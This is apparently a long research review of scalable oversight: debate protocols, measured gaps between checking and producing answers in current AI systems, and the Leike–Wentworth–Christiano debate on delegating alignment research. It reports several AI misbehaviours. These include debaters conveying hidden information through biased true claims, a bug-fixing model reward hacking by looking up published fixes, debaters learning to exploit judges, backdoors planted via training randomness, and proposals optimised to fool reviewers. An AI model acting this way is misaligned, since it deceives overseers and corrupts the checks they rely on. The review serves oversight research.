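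The protocol in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) works without an honest opponent or a robust computation. The oracle digitally signs each answer, so the prover can't invent answers and the verifier can confirm that they are genuine without asking the oracle again. Someone has to hold the signing key and use it honestly. If the oracle is a doctor, the doctor also has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. The signatures protect against false reports of what people said, but the protocol gives up the saving in human time that made debate attractive for training.

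### True statements with another purpose

Even when a protocol always gives the right verdict, Alice may have several true arguments that would win, and she can choose the one that also makes the judge believe something else. For example, if she is correctly arguing that trams are better than buses, she could pick facts that make one construction company look good. Bob has no reason to object, because Alice has said nothing false and the debate isn't about the company.

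Holland and colleagues study this in the protocol where Alice reports probabilities. The verifier has to allow for small errors in her reports, so she can make them slightly too high or too low depending on some hidden fact. These small biases don't affect who wins. The judge learns very little from one report, but the information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for errors in the same direction across a series of rounds. This limits the tactic they studied, but it requires more work from the verifier and doesn't stop debaters from conveying other hidden information.

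Their result shows what the rules permit, but not whether training would produce a debater with such an aim. It still matters for supervision, because people who use debate to check a plan will also act on other beliefs they form while judging.

### Learning to win

A theorem about perfect play doesn't show that two AI systems will learn to play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who know only a range of ways the judge might decide and have to work out from the verdicts which one the judge uses. The debaters never see the correct answers.

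Some problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a limited number of mistakes are impossible to learn when the debaters compete. Competing debaters choose arguments to win, and those aren't always the arguments whose verdicts reveal most about the judge. This doesn't show that cooperation would be safer, since Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to compete because two systems that share a reward could agree on the same lie.

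Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct problems that debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong *k* times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 50 and ten wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels over time, but in these debates it may never do so. The problems are specially constructed, and wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes in typical debates. Still, people will sometimes misjudge, so the result is a good reason not to infer a trained system's reliability from the theorem about perfect play.

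Lechner and colleagues also think, like a commenter on Hubinger's proofs, that no physical machine is likely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come instead from what it has learned about the world. If so, the complexity results describe an advantage that real systems won't have.

### What the theorems take for granted

The protocols differ mainly in what they need in place of a judge who can follow the whole argument:

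| Protocol | Needs an honest opponent? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with perfect play | Yes, with unlimited computing power | A judge who decides the last point correctly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Yes | A procedure that the honest debater can run in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes, but the opponent needn't find the flaw | A stable argument |
| Single prover, robust computation | No | A result that survives a share of wrong answers |
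| Single prover, low-degree oracle | No | Answers that follow a simple polynomial |
| Single prover with rewinding | No | A robust computation and no outside memory |
| Single prover, signed answers | No | A trusted signer for every answer |

In every version that consults an oracle, the oracle's answers also define what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this point about both debate and single-prover protocols. If people misread a harmful clause and approve it, the clause counts as good under the theorem.

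Zhang and colleagues instead model a person who checks an AI system's claim and sometimes makes mistakes. More checks then catch more false claims but also wrongly reject more true ones. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference timetable meets several thousand requirements, but it breaks 5% of them. The organiser checks 60 at random. An organiser who made no mistakes would accept the timetable only about 5% of the time. But if the organiser wrongly sees a broken requirement in 1% of checks, a timetable that meets every requirement has only a 55% chance of passing. To choose a sensible number of checks, someone has to know both how often a check misses a false claim and how often people get a check wrong. Their model covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

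For transit design, most of the work is writing a procedure for telling whether a design is good, in steps that people can judge. The theorems assume that this procedure already exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key limitation of their results that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could have judged correctly with enough careful work. The model doesn't cover tasks that nobody can describe in this way. Barnes and Christiano thought such tasks were common even among people, because experts are often right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check.

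## How large the gap between checking and producing is in current AI systems

Debate needs a judge who gets the small questions right, and reward-based amplification needs an H who can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can measure how well current AI systems judge answers by testing them on questions whose correct answers are known. They usually compare two figures for the same model on the same questions. The solve rate is the share of the model's own answers that are right. The verification rate is the share of answers, right or wrong, that it judges correctly.

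Comparing accuracy at checking with accuracy at producing favours checking, because guessing helps a checker much more than a producer. Someone who judges answers by tossing a coin is right half the time, while someone who guesses the factors of a 300-digit number is almost never right. A model that solves 80% of the questions and then approves all its own answers also judges 80% of them correctly, without checking any.

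### Choosing the better of two answers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found a way round this. They measured how good a model is at checking by how much its checks improve its own answers, and compared three abilities:

- Generating: the model writes one answer, and the researchers record its average quality.
- Discriminating: the model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The researchers record the quality of the one it thinks less likely to be flawed.
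- Critiquing: the model writes a criticism of each answer, and a person decides whether the criticism is valid and how serious it is. The researchers record the quality of the answer with the less serious flaw.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. If it writes two independent answers and picks one at random, it is still right 60% of the time. A perfect checker fails only when both answers are wrong, which happens 16% of the time, so it raises accuracy to 84%. The gap between generating and discriminating is therefore at most 24 points. A model that approves every answer has a gap of zero, because it can only choose between them at random.

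Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to do several artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. The models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. They could therefore recognise better answers than they usually wrote.

However, models were often worse at critiquing than at discriminating. On the summaries, choosing answers by a model's private estimate of whether they were flawed gave better results than choosing by its written criticisms, and this difference didn't shrink in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the criticisms worked better. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may contain knowledge of flaws that they can't or don't put into words. H needs written criticisms because a bare estimate gives H nothing to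 check. The estimates also may not reflect real understanding. A model might rate an answer poorly because its style resembles a careless writer's, without finding a particular mistake.

People who saw the criticisms still found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who didn't. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. The models are now old, and the researchers had no independent standard for a good summary, so they relied on people, who agreed with each other on only about 75% of comparisons.

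Checking can achieve less on tasks without a definite right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that choosing answers by an approximate judgment of quality makes them better on average but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

### Checking olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs do have a standard that experts can apply. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions in numbered steps. Mathematicians marked every step of 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. Of the 1,860 steps, 58% were right. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had every step right.

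Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, each model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving the problem. Pandit and colleagues saw this as reason for some optimism, because a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the best generators to find their errors reliably.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step scores exactly the solve rate. A checker beats the solve rate as soon as it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the weakest of the 29 checkers in the study, did so while missing most errors. Its published scores imply that it approved about 98% of the right steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. It judged about 61% of all steps correctly, compared with a solve rate of 58%.

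Balanced accuracy is a better measure. It averages the share of correct steps a checker approves and the share of wrong steps it catches, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 71% and Llama 54%. GPT-5's result is good evidence that a model can check difficult proofs much better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4's result is less reassuring because the model approved about 97% of the correct steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones.

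Models that were better at solving hard problems were, roughly, also better at checking, and the weakest models approved almost everything. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking such problems may require some minimum ability to solve them. The three leading models also found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises therefore checks less well and has to find errors that are harder to detect.

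Giving a checker more time to think helped considerably, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments from the same model hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues think this is because a checker has to work through a proof in order, so many quick readings can't replace a careful one. Voting would also help little if the quick judgments shared the same mistakes.

The human checking took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review, even though the mathematicians had the official solutions. Gemini took at most about 15 minutes to write a solution. So a model may be more accurate at judging steps than at writing them, while people need ten times as long to check its work as it needs to produce it.

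### Exact checkers and missing specifications

The gap is largest where a program can check answers exactly. For example, a program can check an indefinite integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a small Qwen model on competition integrals. It solved 28.8% at the first attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was right for 57.0%. A checker can pick out the right attempt, so making eight attempts and checking them nearly doubles the success rate. This is the same kind of measurement as choosing the better of two answers, but with eight answers and an almost perfect checker.

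Lai and colleagues then had one model write integrals for another to practise on. The first model scored higher when the second failed, so it could score well by writing problems with wrong answers, but the exact checker rejected those. After three rounds, the second model solved 51.0% of the competition integrals at the first attempt. With an earlier method that had no independent checker, it solved 30.5%, hardly more than before training. Amplification has no such outside checker for transit design, so this result is only weak evidence about how well amplification would work there.

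Programmers can get similar certainty from a program verifier, which checks whether code meets a formal specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training a model on a verifier's results raised its success rate on one set of problems from 66% to 94%. The researchers still added an "integrity audit" that could override the verifier.

The difficulty is writing the specification. *VeriBench* asked coding agents to turn ordinary programs into formally verified ones, which meant writing the theorems as well as proving them. The agents' theorems covered no more than 11% of the reference theorems. The paper judges writing specifications to be at least as serious a bottleneck as finding proofs.

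There may be no gap for factual questions. Someone who doesn't know when a minor composer died usually can't tell whether 1820 is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which a Qwen model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. It suggests the experiment found no gap because it tested widely known facts, which a model can already produce as well as recognise, so whether there is a gap remains open.

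### Whether the relation has reversed for coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software over many steps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that for these agents the usual relation "is reversing", with complex candidate solutions becoming easier to produce and reliably checking them becoming the harder problem. The paper gives two reasons. Users can't say in advance everything they want from a program, so every test or AI judge is only a stand-in for their intentions. A model trained to satisfy the stand-in then learns to exploit the difference between it and those intentions, as Goodhart's law predicts.

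Their best evidence comes from training a model to repair bugs, with a reward for repairs that passed a project's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real bugs, 78% of the trained model's attempts passed. A monitor that examined how the model reached each repair flagged more than half of the successful attempts for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Only 36% of all attempts passed without one. When the researchers penalised shortcuts during training, the model did worse on the tests alone, with a pass rate of 66%, but the pass rate without shortcuts rose to 65%.

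Shortcuts are harder to define when an agent writes a whole program from a description. For these tasks, the team used another AI agent as the evaluator and compared its scores with each project's own tests. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired bugs before scoring the program, or gave reasons to overlook features that didn't work. Better instructions helped, but adding more rules after that made the evaluator worse. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the four models they tried as evaluators. Given up to four programs, it picked the one with the best test results about 70% of the time.

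People's opinions were the standard for judging web pages. An AI judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with them on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on individual scores, so a judge can rank models accurately overall and still be a poor source of rewards.

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues compared a model's ability to write correct steps with its ability to recognise them, using the same proofs and the same experts' marks. The Qwen team instead measured how closely automatic checks agreed with a better standard, and what happened when a model was trained against those checks. They argue from those results that checking is now harder than producing, but they didn't compare the two directly.

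They also cite Rice's theorem in support, but a checker can send back programs it can't judge, and the theorem holds regardless of how well coding agents write code.

Both findings could hold for the same model. It might recognise most mistakes in a program when asked, yet learn to get past the tests used to train it. The Qwen results are more worrying for supervision, because an overseer's judgments will also serve as a training target, whereas the solutions in Hard2Verify came from models that nobody had trained to fool those checkers.

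The value of checking can vary within one task. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several next actions and a checker that chooses among them. At some steps, using the checker made no difference or led to worse choices. When the checker was used only in the final steps, which were 4% of the total, the agent solved 76.6% of its tasks. Checking every few steps didn't bring the same benefit.

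### Debate and consultancy with weaker judges

Other experiments test whether a judge who is given help can evaluate a more capable model. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers usually assign the model the wrong answer half the time, to imitate relying on a single adviser who may be misleading. In debate, the judge also hears from an opponent.

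Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and coding. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's advantage in the first study had therefore come from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see. Quoting doesn't help when the judge has the full material, such as a transit plan, but can't follow it.

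*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps if nothing is hidden. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position it thought was wrong. The last column below gives debate's improvement over consultancy, in points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong answers equally.

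| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

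The difference in solving ability doesn't explain the results. Debate helped only one of the first two pairs, although the difference was about nine points in both. It also helped the Gemini models, where the difference was 50 points. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

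Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. This helps training more than a drop in wrongly rejected answers would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable further benefit, although in the theory of debate they matter because they lead the judge to the false step.

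People have also served as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose one statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. The accuracy of weighted votes among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

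The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. A training signal this inaccurate would reward many false answers. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

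The best format may also depend on how capable the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers think weak judges find an agreed result easier to check, while strong judges learn from the conflict.

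All these comparisons test a single level of oversight, with one judge and a stronger model. Amplification and recursive reward modelling need a chain, in which each system helps supervise a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied such chains using four games: debate, the social deduction game mafia, a game about hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. As Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given difference in ability, but in every game it succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

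Errors add up along a chain as they do in a large tree. If each level successfully supervises the next 90% of the time, and one failure ruins everything above it, a chain of four levels works about 66% of the time. Smaller steps make each level more reliable but require more levels.

### More work than people can review

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI said some of the others might contain errors.

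If a manuscript includes a Lean proof, a computer can check the proof, and reviewers mainly have to make sure that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. If it doesn't, somebody has to read the proof. At the two and a half hours that each olympiad solution took in Hard2Verify, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,800 hours, and research papers usually take far longer.

The same thing is happening with software. In July 2026, He and colleagues published a study of developers whose pull requests roughly doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which other developers usually review before accepting. If each one still takes as long to review, the total reviewing time needed also roughly doubles. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) observes that coding agents write code faster than people can review it, and uses a theorem prover to check the code instead.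 Agents wrote and verified security software this way, including code for encrypted connections.

Neither case means that checking an individual proof or program has become harder. Suppose a developer used to spend ten hours writing a change and a colleague spent one hour reviewing it. If an agent now writes the change in ten minutes, reviewing goes from taking a tenth as long as writing to taking six times as long, even though the reviewer does the same work as before.

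Human checkers may still run out of time. They could let the queue grow, check a sample, or use AI systems to check the rest. Sampling works well if errors are common, but it would probably miss the only false proof among 722. AI checkers could read everything, but someone would need to know how often they miss errors.

### Why known answers matter

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only because someone else knows the answers. The mathematicians in Hard2Verify had official solutions, the coding experiments had tests, and Carro and colleagues knew which of their statements were true. These experiments can show that a particular kind of help makes a weak judge more accurate, or that a judge approves almost everything, which is useful to know before relying on the judge. For example, Elasky and colleagues suggest first testing whether the critic checks better than the judge.

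The results may not carry over to tasks beyond human scale. Researchers choose tasks they can mark, and the features that make a task easy to mark may also make it easier for a judge to check. For example, a proof has definite steps, and running a program usually reveals its bugs. A transit plan has neither advantage, and its faults may take ten years to appear.

The marks can also be wrong. If the mathematicians in Hard2Verify missed a subtle mistake, a checker got credit for missing it too and lost credit for finding it. Such cases are probably rare in olympiad proofs, which have official solutions, but they would matter more as the work became harder for people to mark. Software tests have the same weakness. *VeriBench* points out that coding benchmarks have repeatedly needed stricter tests, which revealed bugs in programs that had passed the old ones.

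Training may also change the results. In most of these experiments, the models being judged had not been trained to persuade those judges. The exceptions had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge in 2026, which made answers to mathematics problems more accurate but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also report that Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation of rewards with debate training than with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

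The hardest thing to predict is how the gap will change as both models and checkers improve. In the 2022 experiments, checking improved faster, but Saunders and colleagues said they had no strong reason to think this was a fundamental trend, and that it might disappear if reinforcement learning trained both abilities. Researchers can repeat the experiment with each new model as long as experts can recognise the flaws. Once a model makes mistakes that neither the experts nor their AI assistants notice, its work will look better than it is, and researchers won't be able to detect the problem from the measured gap.

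## Whether alignment research can be delegated and checked

Alignment research, which produced amplification and debate, is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of the remaining work to AI systems, and their plan depends on people being able to check the results.

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to make faster progress on alignment than people can. He chose this smaller goal because nobody knows whether people can solve alignment completely. Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to prefer this route in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. If human researchers could have solved the problem alone, then AI systems as good as the best of them should be able to solve it too, because they amount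 to more of the same labour.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike lists reasons why an AI system for alignment research is easier to build safely than a general-purpose one. It needs no internet access, no memory between tasks and no goals of its own. It can be expensive to run, because it doesn't compete with other products. It doesn't have to be fully aligned, because people will distrust its work and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. But its work needs closer scrutiny than most, since it would influence how people build the next generation of AI systems, and a power-seeking system could try to use that influence to gain power.

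### Leike's evidence that checking is easier

Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. He cites the belief that P ≠ NP, as well as examples from sport, consumer products, employment and academic research.

Leike gives everyday examples of things that are easier to evaluate than to produce. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, although few of them could play in it. Leike thinks this is true of any sport worth watching, but the example is weak evidence because sports that nobody can follow don't attract spectators. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and dismissals would be random if these assessments were uninformative. His counterexample is nutritional supplements. Buyers would need a laboratory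 to find out what is in them, and many don't contain what the label promises.

Leike estimates that an academic paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers and still agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That level of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The experiment does suggest that reviewers notice something real about a paper in about a hundredth of the time it took to write. It doesn't show that they can tell whether the paper is right, since two committees can like the same mistaken paper. Leike claims only that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

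He accepts that none of this proves his principle for alignment research, and he adds two warnings. First, work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Second, reviewers may have to judge code without running it, in case it does harm. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

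Leike also argues that if alignment research is no easier to check than to produce, human researchers will struggle too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince others that it worked. Commenters under *A minimal viable product for alignment* replied that people could trust a researcher who had solved other problems, and that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but haven't been selected for looking safe when they aren't. One commenter instead expected people to be convinced too easily, because informal arguments can look good and still contain hidden flaws.

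The first two answers seem right. When scientists accept a colleague's work, they rely partly on what they know about the colleague, and they would know much less about an AI system.

### Unaided and AI-assisted evaluation

In the same discussion, Leike separated two claims about checking alignment proposals. The strong claim is that people can tell good proposals from bad ones without help, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, it would be enough to train AI systems on people's ratings. Leike thought the strong claim was unlikely to be true, though he wasn't certain it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

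The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was fairly optimistic about it. In his talk on supervising AI, he gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs, where judging a bug that another model has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

For either claim, accepting a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI system can always write more. Suppose it writes 1,000 proposals, ten of them good. Strict reviewers who reject every bad proposal and nine of the good ones are left with one usable proposal. Lenient reviewers who accept all ten good ones and 2% of the bad ones are left with about thirty, of which about twenty are bad, and they don't know which.

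Leike would apply the same strictness to anything an AI system can't justify. For example, a system might write a program that works only if some large number is prime, and have a reliable hunch but no evidence that it is. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and people then reject the program, whether the hunch was right or the system was trying to insert a bug. This wastes some good work, though Leike thinks alignment research can tolerate the waste better than a commercial product could. For tasks that can only be done by such hunches, the best he can suggest is that people do them themselves.

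### Wentworth's objection from Goodhart's law

John Wentworth thought the plan ignored the main problem. If designers train a system to produce alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward strategies that fool the reviewer. He concluded that evaluation isn't easier than generation "when Goodhart is the main problem to begin with".

Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work far beyond what they can produce, often without a formal statement of what they are looking for. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgments, and recognising good work is not much easier than doing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

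Wentworth thought checking is easy in some fields because somebody has already found a robust mathematical definition of the thing in question, and that it isn't easy in parts of physics that lack one. Alignment doesn't yet have such definitions, and he saw finding them as the purpose of his kind of research. Christiano answered that people can recognise a robust definition much more easily than they can invent one. He added that recognition can be non-trivial without being as hard as generation.

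Many students can see that the modern definition of a limit works, though mathematicians took a very long time to find it. But students test it against examples where they already know what the answer should be. Researchers have few such examples for testing a definition of "deception" that has to cover systems smarter than any that exist.

### Counting the proposals

Another commenter tried to put numbers on the problem, treating a proposal as a string of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters:

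| Strings | Number |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Coherent English | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer | 2²⁰⁰ |
| Proposals that would actually work | 2¹⁰⁰ |

The numbers are invented for illustration. A system that picks at random from the promising proposals has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 10³⁰, of picking one that works. To reliably pick one that works, it needs what the commenter called 100 bits of selection towards truth, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Selecting harder for proposals that look good doesn't provide those bits. Honest human researchers get them by trying to find out what is true, so most of the few ideas they reach are ones that work. The commenter thought it plausible that an AI system could get those 100 bits somehow.

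More careful review helps less than one would hope. The guess in a later comment was that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would pass a quick check during training, 2²⁵⁰ would pass after Christiano thought about them for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. By that guess, even five years of thought would leave about 10¹⁵ convincing proposals for each one that worked.

Wentworth thought it much easier to trick reviewers than to write a good alignment proposal. He considered all the ten-page documents that a reviewer would judge to be good proposals. Requiring that they also *be* good adds another complicated condition, and he argued that in a space of documents this large, each such condition makes the set exponentially smaller.

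Christiano replied that the argument doesn't depend on who writes the document, so it applies just as well to people. It implies that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, nearly all of the results will be persuasive and wrong. He called this implication "kind of true and kind of not true". He also thought people would get better estimates by imagining that they were delegating the work to sociopaths.

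Wentworth answered that a human author can observe the thinking behind a proposal and trust that thinking as well as the proposal itself. An author who explains the thinking clearly can give others some of the same assurance, because people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that it can more easily invent a train of thought for them to read than follow one.

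Christiano also replied that how well people can evaluate arguments "absolutely determines" whether delegating is easier than doing the work themselves. An argument whose conclusion stays the same until reviewers are almost perfect seemed obviously wrong to him. He expected that fooling people is easier than doing good work when reviews are short, but that good work quickly becomes easier when reviews are long and well-informed critics are looking for holes. Wentworth agreed that this was their point of disagreement, and the discussion ended there.

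The counts can't settle the matter, because no author picks documents at random. What matters is how often the author produces good work, *g*, and how often reviewers accept good proposals, *t*, and bad ones, *f*. The share of accepted proposals that are good is

gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

Suppose 10% of a system's proposals are good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 64% of the accepted proposals are good, however many convincing bad proposals could exist. This supports Christiano's point that the quality of evaluation has to matter.

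But *f* depends on the author as well as the reviewers. If training rewards the system for getting proposals accepted, its bad proposals will increasingly be of the kinds that reviewers miss, so a value of *f* measured on honest authors is weak evidence about *f* for such a system. Once reviewers accept bad proposals at the same 80% rate as good ones, only 10% of the accepted proposals are good, the same as before review. Wentworth's worry therefore applies even without the counting argument.

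One commenter pointed out that the problem arises only when the designers train on people's verdicts. They could instead train a system to imitate the research people already produce, which would still speed up the work considerably. But as with imitative amplification, the system won't get far beyond the ideas human researchers would have had.

### How long it took to recognise a good cipher

The commenter who expected people to be too credulous cited the history of cryptography as evidence. Another replied that there was "basically no question" that good encryption systems are easier to recognise than to invent, and that the same is true of attacks on those systems and of arguments that a formal definition is inadequate.

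The first commenter then asked about AES, a widely used method of encryption. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to find out which attacks a cipher must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes in a message change the encrypted version. The commenter guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure, so people still don't fully know how to recognise a good cipher. If they learned how, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

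The two commenters were counting different kinds of work. Cryptographers need to learn what can go wrong with ciphers only once, and that knowledge helps both designers and reviewers. After that, assessing one more cipher may well take less work than designing it. Alignment researchers still have most of this learning to do, since they don't know what all the attacks are. Until they know, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a proposal has only weak evidence that it is sound.

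AI systems could help by searching for attacks, because a working attack is usually easy to confirm. But a cryptographer can test an attack on a real cipher without risk and replace the cipher if it breaks, while people testing an AI system more capable than they are may not be able to do either. The first commenter also considered cryptography easier than alignment, and thought philosophy might be a better comparison.

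### Wentworth's account of the disagreement

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced most of his differences with Christiano to this question. He uses "delta" to mean a small difference between two people's pictures of the world that accounts for many of their other disagreements. If he assumed that checking is generally easy, he could reproduce most of Christiano's views.

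For example, he would then expect companies to make good products, because customers would notice bad ones, and large organisations to work reasonably well. He would expect few easy improvements to remain in AI software, and so a smoother increase in AI capabilities. Delegating alignment research to AI would also make sense. Wentworth himself thinks the delegator's incompetence usually limits the result, because people don't know what they want or what to pay attention to. He calls HCH "the infinite bureaucracy", with the ordinary problems of delegation plus recursion. He gave the view he attributed to Christiano almost no chance of being right, though he still thought AI systems might successfully do most alignment work.

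Several commenters said that he had misunderstood Christiano. One said that Christiano doesn't consider checking easy in general and thinks, for example, that it is hard to verify when hiring whether someone is good at the job. Another objected that HCH is a definition for thought experiments, and that a single AI system could be designed to mimic it. Christiano didn't reply. One commenter said that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after going to work for the US government.

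Christiano's 2022 comments support the objectors, since he puts alignment "in the middle" and thinks recognizing good work is sometimes not much easier than producing it. The point about HCH is correct but only partly answers Wentworth, because the training target for a single model that mimics HCH is still whatever the bureaucracy would have concluded, including its mistakes.

Rohin Shah replied that the slogan is only that checking is *easier* than producing, and that neither his views nor Christiano's relied much on checking being *easy*. He had a different argument for delegating safety research. If AI capabilities don't jump suddenly and each increase brings new problems, he argued, people will at some point have AI systems twice as smart as they are and need to align systems four times as smart. If they failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone probably won't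 change much. If they succeeded, those systems will surely improve their chances of aligning the next ones.

This is a good argument for using the help if it is trustworthy. But people have to know which of the two cases they are in, and they can only find out by checking. In an intermediate case, the systems are honest but bad at judging alignment research, and their confident mistakes make things worse. Shah said the difficulty of checking bears on whether to slow AI progress, though he didn't consider this central.

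### Buying a refrigerator

Wentworth's main evidence came from the objects in his house. If he picked one at random, such as his refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy.

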